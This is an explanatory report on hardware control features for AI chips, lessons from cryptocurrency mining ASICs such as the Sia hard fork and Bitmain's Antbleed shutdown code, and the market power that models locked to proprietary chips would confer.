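A rule requiring control features in chips is easier to introduce because few companies design and make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI, and TSMC manufactures them. If Nvidia added a location check to its standard firmware, the change could reach a large share of the world's AI chips. That reach comes from Nvidia's market share and doesn't require Nvidia to reserve its chips for its own use.

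The bill text published by the House Select Committee on China in 2025 defines the products the Act covers by their export classification. It doesn't single out Nvidia or any kind of chip, so a sufficiently powerful TPU would presumably be covered just as a GPU would.

The requirement applies only to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, so it does not cover chips that a company keeps for its own use in the country. Google could run a million TPUs in its American data centres without the Act applying to any of them. This is a gap if the aim is to monitor frontier training, but not if the aim is to prevent smuggling, since those chips never reach a foreign buyer. Google's decision to sell TPU systems could bring more of them under the rules.

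Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two Reuters sources who say that Google's parent company monitors the location of its own chips, called TPUs, to protect against theft and other security breaches. This suggests that a proprietary chip can have a working control feature, but the feature works for the chip's owner. A government or rival company would have to trust Google's own account of the results.

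Every additional design also creates work for inspectors. Anthropic uses four families of chip for Claude. If a treaty limited the computation used to train a model, a secure counter on Nvidia's GPUs would not measure training on TPUs or Trainium. Each design would need its own counter, and inspectors would have to check that all of them counted the same way. The networks that link the chips also differ, and O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing management software could enforce limits across every combination of chips and network equipment.

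The spread of proprietary chips could therefore make outside verification harder, even if every company cooperated. A common standard would help, and Petrie and Aarne include compatibility with different accelerators among their design goals. But many of the fastest and most secure options need the manufacturer's help, and a company may not want to reveal details of a chip that gives it a competitive advantage.

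### Do control features make chips less secure?

A feature that lets a regulator control a chip could also be useful to an attacker. Nvidia argued in 2025 that kill switches and backdoors (hidden ways to get into a system) would help hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who gained control of a licensing system might be able to shut down thousands of data centres that had broken no rules. A failure that prevented chips from renewing their licences in time could have the same effect.

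Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to address this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft that did not require kill switches and would have prohibited features that weakened cybersecurity or disabled a chip without due process. The Commerce Secretary would also have had to ensure that the required mechanisms did not introduce weaknesses attackers could exploit. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 calls for consultation with experts in software, firmware and hardware security.

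The reply is fairly convincing for location checks. A chip only has to sign a response to a message, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already report their temperature and power use. But new software can contain mistakes, and records of where thousands of valuable chips are would be worth stealing. The reply is weaker for licences like those Foster has in mind, because the regulator must be able to disable unlicensed chips, and a legal ban on misusing that power would not prevent a hacker from gaining it.

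Splitting up the power to disable the chips would reduce the danger. Petrie and his colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments for some decisions. An attacker would then have to compromise several governments to disable the chips. But if keeping the chips running also required approval, one or two governments could hold up everyone else, so the rules would have to specify what happens when the group can't agree.

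### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

The dispute over backdoors is also political. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator gave no public evidence of one, but it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. There is precedent for a hidden means of remote control in the Antbleed case of 2017, which involved Bitcoin mining machines.

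China's later objections to the chip bills have been broader. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who accused the United States of politicizing trade and disrupting supply chains. The reported remarks do not mention backdoors. China has a commercial interest in discouraging the use of American chips, but its concern about backdoors is reasonable. Chinese officials cannot easily confirm that a tracking feature in a closed American design does only what Nvidia says it does, and American officials would have the same problem with a Huawei chip.

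### Could rivals trust the same chip?

A closed design can work well when everyone trusts its owner. Google can rely on its own tracking system, and the Commerce Department can audit Nvidia under American law. Rival states have no such relationship with the owner, so they would want to examine the design themselves.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes existing commercial security features as a poor starting point for control features in chips. Manufacturers often tie these security features closely to their own proprietary systems, which makes them hard for other companies to copy. Chipmakers are also under pressure to release products quickly, and their customers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. Open projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for security chips, let anyone look for flaws.

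A skilled designer could hide a subtle weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency did this with two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. Inspectors would also have to watch the chips being made, because a factory could produce something different from the published design.

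If the states can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be of little use without a matching one in the other. Other countries could trust the result as long as they believed the two rivals would not conspire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of a chip.

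The enclosure is harder to make trustworthy than the processor. Mathematicians and engineers can check the logic of a processor that someone else designed, but the methods for assessing physical protection are less rigorous. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one country's enclosure inside another's, or having each side build the enclosures for its rival's chips. In the second arrangement, each side would want to make enclosures that the other could not open.

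The accelerator could remain proprietary. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design doesn't require anyone to trust the accelerator's internal operation, because the guarantee processor can observe the data going in and out. Google could keep most of a TPU's design secret while American and Chinese experts examined the small chip that monitored it. Ansari cautions that nobody has yet shown how much this would slow the accelerator down. If the slowdown proved small, companies could offer outside verification without revealing the designs they compete on.

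## What happened when cryptocurrency mining moved to specialized chips?

Specialized chips quickly drove other hardware out of Bitcoin mining, and one company, Bitmain, makes most of these chips. Some other cryptocurrencies changed their rules to keep such chips out. Sia disabled every mining chip except those made by its sister company, which is the closest existing parallel to an AI developer tying its models to its own hardware.

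### What a miner computes

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts. Thousands of computers hold copies of the same list of transactions, and miners compete to add the next batch, or block. A miner combines the new transactions with an arbitrary number and runs them through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any data into a string of 256 ones and zeros (a hash). The miner wins new bitcoin if the hash, read as a number, is low enough:

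SHA-256(SHA-256(block data, including the arbitrary number)) < target

Nobody knows how to work backwards from a low hash, so miners have to guess. The network adjusts the target so that someone finds a block about every ten minutes. At the end of 2024 miners were making almost 796 quintillion guesses per second, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). A block therefore took about 4.8 × 10²³ guesses on average.

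The calculation has stayed the same since 2009, so a chip designer can fit a circuit to it very closely. David Vorick described some of the savings in his 2019 talk *ASIC design for mining*. Each guess takes 128 rounds of arithmetic, but the chip can usually detect a failed guess by round 121 and skip the rest. Engineers who place the wires by hand do two to five times better than automatic tools. The chipmaker Bitfury ran its chips at 0.27 volts, less than half the voltage at which factories normally guarantee their standard parts. This work is slow and is worth doing only if the calculation stays the same. Nvidia can't do as much of it, because a GPU has to run many different programs.

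Vorick was the lead developer of Sia, a file-storage network with its own cryptocurrency, and he ran Obelisk, which made mining machines in competition with Bitmain. Much of the public information about secret mining comes from him, and he had a commercial interest in how people saw his rivals.

### From home computers to ASICs

The first Bitcoin miners used the CPUs in their home computers. Some had switched to GPUs by October 2010, and some moved to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, in 2011. Manufacturers delivered the first Bitcoin ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) in 2013. The network's computing power grew more than 400-fold that year, after less than tripling in 2012.

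Older hardware could not mine profitably after that, because miners compete for a fixed reward. In mid-2024 the average machine used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses, and the typical mining firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour. At those rates, the electricity for one block at the end of the year cost about $168,000, and the new coins were worth about $292,000. Vorick estimated that any hardware other than a Bitcoin ASIC is at least a thousand times less efficient. A miner using such hardware would have spent at least $168 million on electricity to earn the same $292,000.

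Bitmain has benefited most from the move to specialized chips. Between June and September 2024, 49 mining firms with 48% of Bitcoin's computing power completed a survey by Cambridge Judge Business School. Among the 46 that reported their hardware, weighted by computing power, Bitmain had made 82.0% of it, MicroBT 15.0% and Canaan 2.1%.

The sample leans heavily towards the United States, and the survey collected no figures on computing power in China, so Bitmain's true share could be several points higher or lower. Other estimates are similar, though. The blog post *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (2018) quotes Vorick's 2017 statement that one company produced about 80% of Bitcoin mining chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren used a figure of 90% in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

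The formula is public and anyone may design a chip for it, but a newcomer needs capital, expertise and a place in the queue at a chip factory. One firm has therefore led the market for years. Vorick said in 2019 that TSMC and Samsung manufactured practically all mining chips.

### Monero's secret miners

The cryptocurrency Monero used a mining calculation meant to keep ASICs out. According to Vorick's sources, someone built ASICs for it anyway and began using them in early 2017. He wrote in May 2018 that these machines had supplied more than half of Monero's computing power for almost a year before anyone noticed.

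Whoever controls more than half of a network's computing power can rewrite its recent transaction history and spend the same coins twice, which miners call a 51% attack. The secret miners apparently never tried this. They were earning a large share of all new Monero, and an attack would have drawn attention to them and probably lowered its price.

The estimate is hard to check. Vorick told the podcast Unchained that several groups had been mining Monero secretly but that he couldn't reveal how he knew.

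Developers changed Monero's mining calculation in April 2018, which made the existing ASICs useless for mining it. They planned to keep changing it about every six months, faster than a manufacturer could recover the cost of a new chip. Vorick thought in 2019 that this approach would work for another year or two at most, because at least two mining chips in development were flexible enough to handle the changes.

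In November 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated programs, the kind of work a CPU does well. A chip that mined Monero efficiently would need most of the parts of a CPU, so its designer could leave out much less. Vorick argued that custom hardware can beat general-purpose hardware at any fixed algorithm, and he may be right. But people with ordinary computers can still compete if the custom chip is three times better than a CPU rather than a thousand times better.

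### Ethereum stops mining

Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a calculation that needed a lot of memory, which suited GPUs. By 2018 Bitmain was selling an ASIC for it. Some developers proposed a replacement called ProgPoW, which would use more of a GPU's circuits and keep changing the program, so that a specialized chip would have little advantage over a GPU.

The proposal split the community. Supporters wanted to protect the many people who mined with GPUs. Opponents objected that it would favour Nvidia and AMD, and some feared that Ethereum would break into two rival currencies. Vorick expected ASICs for ProgPoW to be between 3 and 30 times better than GPUs, though he made ASICs and so had a commercial interest in the claim. He had also pointed out in 2017 that GPU mining was already concentrated. Three mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing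 power and share the rewards, controlled more than 60% of Ethereum's mining power.

Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW. In September 2022 it replaced mining with proof of stake, a system in which people who process transactions deposit coins, which they can lose if they cheat. GPU owners could sell their chips or use them for other work, including AI. People with Ethereum ASICs could use them only to mine smaller currencies that relied on the same calculation.

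### Sia and its sister company

Vorick was chief executive of Nebulous, which employed Sia's main developers and owned Obelisk. Obelisk took orders for a Sia mining machine before it had one to ship, and two competitors shipped theirs first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Nebulous announces Obelisk and its plan for a Sia ASIC |
| November 2017 | Bitmain starts mining Sia in secret with its own ASIC |
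| January 2018 | Bitmain puts this machine, the A3, on sale |
| April 2018 | Innosilicon, another Chinese manufacturer, announces a faster one |
| August 2018 | Obelisk ships its first machines, having missed a deadline in June |
| October 2018 | Nebulous announces a change of rules that will disable its rivals' machines |

Vorick accused Bitmain of exploiting its customers. He estimated that the company spent less than $10 million developing the A3 and sold more than $20 million worth within eight minutes of announcing it. The first buyers received their machines quickly, and some earned $800 a day. Bitmain then sold a much larger second batch. Vorick suspected that these buyers would never mine enough Sia to recover what they paid for the machines, even with free electricity.

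Bitmain (2018) replied that his calculations were "merely speculative". It said it had limited the A3 to one per customer at launch and restricted the number it sold in each round, to prevent hoarding. It also dismissed as a conspiracy theory his suggestion that it had tried to stop Obelisk from manufacturing in China. But it gave no sales figures for the A3, which would have been the simplest answer to the charge that it had flooded the market. When a reader complained that customers could buy 50 of a later machine, Bitmain answered that the one-per-customer limit had applied only to the first batch.

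### How Sia disabled its rivals' chips

Obelisk could fight back because it had built a hidden circuit into its chips that let them follow either Sia's existing rules or a slightly different version. Vorick credits the idea to the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell. If someone attacks a network, its developers can switch to the second version, which disables the attacker's machines and leaves the prepared ones running. Ideally, each manufacturer would build in a different variation, so that the developers could disable one company's chips and keep everyone else's running. Vorick called using such a switch "a political nightmare".

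Sia's team first refused to disable Bitmain's machines. In a letter that CriptoNoticias reported, the team called Bitmain a serious threat but said that disabling them would compromise Sia's values of fairness and decentralization. By October 2018 it had changed its mind. CoinDesk's *Kill Switch Engage* (2018) reports that Innosilicon was then doing 37.5% of all Sia mining itself, according to Vorick, and selling its machines for roughly double what they cost. Vorick later acknowledged that nobody had directly attacked the network, but said many users regarded the secret development of ASICs as an attack.

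The new rule took effect on 1 November and, according to Sia's own history of its rule changes, "crippled" the A3 and other ASICs not made by Obelisk. Vorick had expected it to ruin tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. CoinDesk's *Sia Completes Hard Fork as Bricked Miners Form Rival Blockchain* (2018) reports that the network's difficulty setting, which keeps blocks ten minutes apart, then had to fall by about 98%. This implies that only about 2% of the old computing power was left. Because of a coding error, the remaining miners first had to find one block at the old difficulty. With 2% of the power, that would take about 500 minutes on average instead of ten, and Sia did stop for hours.

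The change left Obelisk as the only maker of competitive Sia machines. Vorick thought Innosilicon and Bitmain could have new chips ready in three or four months at the earliest. He acknowledged that losing most of its computing power made Sia less secure in the short term, but said that control of the rest was much more widely spread, with "community members" holding 87%. Nearly all of them must have been using machines from Obelisk, his company.

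Critics called the change protectionist. The timing supports them, since Nebulous refused to act in January, when Obelisk had nothing to sell, and went ahead once customers had their machines. But a discussion on Reddit showed broad support, and the proposal there aimed to protect Obelisk's customers rather than the company. The two motives are hard to separate because the change served both the company and its customers.

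Some owners of disabled machines kept the old rules and called their version SiaClassic. At least two other groups started their own versions. Obelisk offered a service called Launchpad, in which it would design a calculation for a new cryptocurrency and a machine to mine it. In return, Obelisk would be the only supplier of miners for a time. Obelisk planned to make money from exclusive hardware, and no attacker was involved.

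### Do specialized chips make their owners more loyal?

Supporters of ASICs argue that people who own machines with only one use have a reason to protect the network. Someone who spent $100 million on Bitcoin ASICs and then attacked Bitcoin would damage confidence in the currency and be left with machines that are good for little else. Cambridge Judge Business School makes this argument when it calls collusion among large mining firms rather unlikely.

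GPU owners have less to lose than owners of specialized chips, because they can go back to other work after an attack. In May 2018 an attacker gained control of Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin that people could mine with GPUs, and defrauded cryptocurrency exchanges. Readers' comments on *ASICs and Mining Centralization* quote a news report on this attack, and another that blames websites where people rent out mining hardware.

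ASICs also make an attack more expensive to prepare. Vorick reasoned that an attack on Bitcoin that costs $100,000 with ASICs would cost $100 million with ordinary hardware, which is a thousand times less efficient. An outsider would have to buy ASICs in large numbers from one of a few manufacturers.

The argument is strongest for attacks by outsiders and weaker for attacks by people who already own most of the machines. *ASICs and Mining Centralization* concludes that cryptocurrencies depend on the "self-restraint" of a few dominant players. If Vorick is right, Monero's secret miners did show restraint, but nobody else knew the network depended on their restraint.

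Owners can also abuse their position without destroying the value of their machines. In the second half of 2024, four mining pools directed more than three-quarters of Bitcoin's computing power, and a pool's operator largely decides which transactions go into its blocks. An operator who left out certain people's payments would do much less damage to the price of Bitcoin than one who stole coins. Miners can switch pools almost instantly, which limits the operators' power.

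### Antbleed

In April 2017 critics of Bitmain publicized a feature, later known as Antbleed, in the firmware of its Antminer machines. The machines regularly contacted a Bitmain server and would stop mining if the reply contained an instruction to stop. Because they did not check that the reply came from Bitmain, anyone who could intercept or redirect the connection could also have shut them down.

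Bitmain said the feature was meant to help owners whose machines had been stolen. It cited about 1,000 Antminers in China in 2014 and about 2,000 in Georgia in 2015 that hosting companies had withheld from their owners. It also cited the loss of some of its own machines in Canada in 2017, but that cannot have been a reason for building the feature, because Bitmain had already abandoned the work and shut down the test server in December 2016. The unfinished code stayed in five models, including the Antminer S9. Bitmain called this a bug, apologized, admitted that outsiders could have exploited it, and released firmware without the code.

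The explanation is plausible, since phones have similar features. But a company that wanted to be able to shut down its customers' machines for other reasons could have written the same code. Bitmain had published the firmware's source code, so anyone could have found the feature, but the company told owners about it only after the controversy began.

The feature would also have been weak protection against theft. Bitmain told worried owners they could block the machine's connection to the server by changing one setting, and a thief could have done the same. The feature would have worked best against honest owners who didn't know about it. Bitmain promised that any future version would be off by default and that customers could run it from their own server.

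American officials were still worried about Bitmain's machines years later. In May 2024 President Biden blocked a mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, partly because its foreign-made equipment could be used for spying, according to Bitcoin Magazine. In November 2025 Bloomberg revealed a months-long federal investigation called Operation Red Sunset. According to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, the Department of Homeland Security had examined whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely to spy or to damage the power grid, and inspectors had checked chips and firmware at US ports.

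Officials would not say what they found. Bitmain said it knew of no such investigation and called the claim that it could control machines remotely "unequivocally false". American Bitcoin, a mining company that Eric Trump cofounded, said its own security tests had found no way to access the machines remotely. The company had bought 16,000 of them for $314 million, so it is not a neutral judge.

In a letter dated 26 March 2026, Warren asked the Commerce Department what, if anything, it was doing about Bitmain and whether the Trump family's business ties had influenced it. None of this shows that Bitmain's current machines contain a remote control, but because the Antbleed code existed, the company's assurances are harder to accept without an independent inspection.

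### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The mining example makes chip restrictions look much stronger than they would be for AI. A miner whose hardware is a thousand times less efficient than his competitors' can't make a profit. In OpenAI's tests, the efficiency gap between Jalapeño and Nvidia's chips was about fourfold at most, and a thief only needs a stolen model's answers to be worth more than the electricity used to produce them.

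Most AI accelerators also run many models. Only a chip with a single model wired into it is as inflexible as a Bitcoin ASIC.

Changing the rules works in mining because miners need other users to accept their results. After November 2018, Innosilicon's machines could still do the old calculation just as fast, but they lost most of their value because other Sia users no longer accepted the results. SiaClassic did accept them, but according to Vorick it had very little support. A stolen model doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance, so if Anthropic changed Claude's architecture or moved it to a new chip, a readable copy of the old weights would still answer questions.

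A developer would have something like Sia's power only over copies of a model that still need its permission, such as encrypted copies that must fetch a key each time they start. The developer could refuse to provide the key, which is a good reason to make keys expire quickly.

Bitcoin's security depends on many independent miners, so its supporters consider Bitmain's 82% share a failure. A company trying to protect its model's weights, by contrast, wants as few people as possible to be able to run them, and would be happy with hardware that only one firm could supply. The history of mining suggests that specialized chips can produce this kind of concentration, but the firm that came to dominate the market was a manufacturer that neither Bitcoin's developers nor its users had chosen.

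Some of the lessons carry over despite these differences. Sia's experience suggests that a chip won't stay exclusive just because one company thought of it first. Bitmain was mining with its own Sia ASIC within about five months of Obelisk's announcement. A competitor would need much longer to develop an AI accelerator than a mining ASIC, which is fairly cheap to develop, at $3–5 million for the masks and initial factory costs on the processes Vorick described in 2019. The hidden circuit worked better because rivals didn't know what to copy, but Sia had to publish the new rule to use it, and rivals could then design chips to match. A secret key inside an AI chip, as in the LLA scheme, can be used without becoming public, so it could last longer.

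Sia also shows how hard it is to trust a restriction when the same people write the rules and sell the hardware. Vorick may have sincerely believed that Innosilicon endangered the network, but users had only his word for much of the evidence, and his company gained a temporary monopoly. An AI developer that locked its models to its own chip and called this a safety measure would face the same suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by letting an outside body examine the threat and the lock before imposing the lock on customers.

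Antbleed, the remote shutdown code in Bitmain's mining machines, shows what can go wrong with remote controls in AI chips. A shutdown feature has to verify who is giving the order, and the manufacturer has to tell buyers about it before they discover it. Bitmain removed its code soon after the discovery, but eight years later American inspectors were opening its machines at the ports.

The Monero case matters most for governments that want to know who has computing power. A mining network's total computing power is public, yet according to Vorick, one group supplied more than half of Monero's for almost a year without anyone noticing. AI has no such public total. The largest AI data centres are easy to see from space, as Epoch AI's work on Horinger showed, but a new and unusually efficient chip in an ordinary-looking building would be much harder to detect.

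## Who gains market power if models depend on proprietary chips?

The chips' owners would gain the most market power, and most of them are already very large companies. Google and Amazon design AI chips, rent them out, and own shares in an AI developer that rents them. Their chips give big buyers such as Anthropic and OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia. Newcomers benefit much less from that alternative, and they would have fewer options than they do now if leading models ran only on one company's hardware.

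### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia-designed chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths in November. The Chinese business site Huxiu puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90%. That figure probably measures sales, which would exclude most of the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres.

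Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. The first three rows of the table show who owns the world's AI computing power, and the last row shows how much two developers use, most of it rented. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Companies | Share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% |
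| Google alone | About 25% |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (use) | 15–20% |

The five American companies owned 63% of the computing power at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share rose over the two years in which Google and Amazon greatly expanded their chip production, so a wider choice of chip designs did not spread the computing power among more owners.

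These figures are estimates. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top figure is about twice the bottom one, and the figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The balance may also have shifted since. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together, they had about half the computing power of all Google's TPUs at the end of 2025.

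### The cost of a chip programme

A company that designs its own chip can pay much less for each one. In Epoch AI's data, a 2024 version of the TPU, Google's own chip, cost the company about $4,100 and had 93% of the rated computing power of Nvidia's H100. An H100 cost its buyer about $25,000. Google paid its suppliers about $4,400 for as much computing power as one H100, less than a fifth of the H100's price. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit, and part is Google's own spending on design and software, which the $4,400 leaves out.

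A company can recover that spending only if it needs enough chips:

break-even number of chips = cost of the chip programme / saving per chip

A hypothetical programme that cost $500 million and saved $20,600 per chip would pay for itself after about 24,000 chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. The programme would add about $560 to the cost of each chip for a company buying a gigawatt's worth, but $500,000 for a startup that needs 1,000 chips. The startup would also struggle to get Google's prices from suppliers, so it would need more than 24,000 chips to break even.

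A new chip company with a good design still has to secure manufacturing capacity and memory. Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC to make their chips, and Huxiu reports that Nvidia has used its long relationship with TSMC to secure advanced manufacturing capacity. Only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory. These suppliers have good reason to favour customers who can commit to huge orders years ahead. If a popular model ran only on one company's chip, demand for the model would help that company make such commitments.

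### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In January 2025, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The study examines three such partnerships and draws on the companies' internal documents, though the published version conceals which company wrote what.

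| Investor and developer | Reported investment by January 2025 | Reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investor paid the developer, which agreed to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. One cloud company noted that it was taking little risk, because it could use the new data centres itself or rent them to others if the developer ran out of money.

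According to the documents, at least one cloud company also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's hardware. The partners also helped design the chips, and one participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for their price. Anthropic, for example, works with Amazon on future generations of Trainium. OpenAI has since agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so Anthropic's advice may help its main rival.

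Several cloud companies had access to their AI developer partners' models, training methods or customer numbers while building competing models themselves. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI developers would need from data centres. A developer that depended on one type of chip would find it harder to refuse terms that gave a cloud company this kind of access.

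Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now regrets not investing in Anthropic early. 新智元's *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium and that he will not repeat the mistake. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025 and invested another $10 billion when Anthropic went public a year later.

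Huang has an interest in presenting Anthropic as an exception, and "all" is an exaggeration, since Google Cloud has more than 100 significant TPU customers. But Parekh reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs, which would be about 70% of the $567 billion maximum in its prospectus. By that measure, Anthropic depends on Google much more than the gigawatts in its announced deals suggest.

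### Fewer places to run a model

Changing suppliers was slow even before anyone proposed locking models to chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found a change labelled "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code from December 2020, 17 months later. A developer that relies on a chip available from only one cloud has to switch chips and clouds at the same time. Coding agents have since made switching chips easier, but long contracts and spending commitments remain.

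Locking a model to one type of chip would affect customers more than the developer. If Anthropic locked a copy of Claude to TPUs, it would still have the original weights and could prepare another copy for Trainium. A bank that had bought the right to run the TPU copy in its own data centre would have to buy TPUs or ask Anthropic for a different version.

Independent hosting companies would lose business too. Today a small company can rent GPUs, download an open model and sell access to it. Others can do the same, so none of them can charge much more than the rest. If the developer published only a TPU version, Google would decide who could host the model by deciding who got TPUs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, a closed model. If it ran only on one of those companies' chips, the other two would have to get chips from that rival to keep selling it.

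### Nvidia's deal with Groq

A large chipmaker can also gain from a rival design without buying the company behind it. The startup Groq made inference chips that competed with Nvidia's GPUs. On 24 December 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its most important employees, including its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. In a letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion, while PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia's $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026) puts it at $17 billion.

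The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can offer the same technology to others, and Groq still exists as a company. Even so, the two senators wrote that the deal appeared designed to avoid antitrust review. The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the announcement, according to Free Press Journal.

An antitrust case may be hard to prove. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that the usual test is whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Officials would have to argue that the deal worked like a merger, and might point out that Groq can hardly compete as before without the people who designed its chips. Nvidia later made a similar deal with Poolside, paying $6 billion to license its system for building models and hiring 109 of its staff.

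Groq's technology may reach far more customers through Nvidia than it would have on its own, but buyers have lost a supplier with a strong incentive to undercut Nvidia. AMD's purchase of Taalas removed another independent maker of inference chips. New rivals may replace them, since Huxiu cites a count of about 150 companies developing more than 200 AI chips. However, a startup that expects a lucrative offer from Nvidia may aim for that instead of competing for years.

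### What competition authorities have found

No authority has concluded that proprietary AI chips break competition law. The FTC's staff did not measure the effect on competition or assess whether anyone had acted illegally. They identified areas to watch, including whether the partnerships make it harder for others to get computing power and skilled staff, make it harder to change suppliers, or give cloud companies sensitive information.

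Two of the commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson later became FTC chair, and in January 2026 he said the agency would review deals in which a company hires a startup's staff instead of buying the startup. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited his remark when they asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that were illegal.

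Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and closed both. Merger inquiries are poorly suited to dependence on chip suppliers, because a supplier can influence a developer without controlling it. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, yet Anthropic would be in serious trouble if either cut off its chips. France's authority began a broader study of the generative AI market in February 2024.

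### Do custom chips help newcomers?

There is a good case that proprietary chips increase competition. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a high-end accelerator and keeps roughly 75% of the price as profit, about 20 percentage points more than its closest competitor, according to Huxiu. Google and Amazon can offer cheaper chips and still make money. Google now sells TPUs to outsiders, and AI tools helped OpenAI design its Jalapeño chip in nine months. Each of these developments threatens Nvidia's position, and none requires locking a model to a chip.

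So far the biggest buyers have gained most. Anthropic can negotiate with four chip designers, and OpenAI plans to buy TPUs as well, according to Parekh. A startup that rents a few hundred GPUs lacks that bargaining power and has been paying more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Nvidia has not obviously suffered from the competition. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes it as gaining ground in inference, the market most custom chips are meant for.

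Selling TPUs to outsiders should eventually help smaller companies. Oracle will rent them out, so a startup that doesn't want to deal with Google will have another option. But big customers may take most of the supply. In documents that the FTC obtained, one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. In 2023, a cloud company said it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed many GPUs for a short time and couldn't sign long contracts.

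The squeeze could get worse. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two customers would have about 36% after two years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth that fast would be extremely expensive to sustain. But it shows how quickly two customers could absorb new supply, whichever company designed the chips.

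Faster chip design lowers only one of the barriers. If AI tools cut the cost of the hypothetical $500 million programme to $100 million, the break-even point would fall from about 24,000 chips to about 4,900. A medium-sized cloud company could then afford its own design. A startup that needed 1,000 chips would still be better off buying them than designing its own, and both companies would have to wait for factory space.

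Compatibility with existing chips may help newcomers more than additional chip designs would. Amazon says Trainium4 will support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, which would let a data centre combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster. Customers could then add cheaper chips gradually, but they would still depend partly on Nvidia, which controls the technology that links the chips. A model locked to one chip design could not use such a mix.

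### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which research ideas succeed. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker later worked with Mince and colleagues on their comparison of GPUs and TPUs.

Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training one by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the many simple calculations this required. GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

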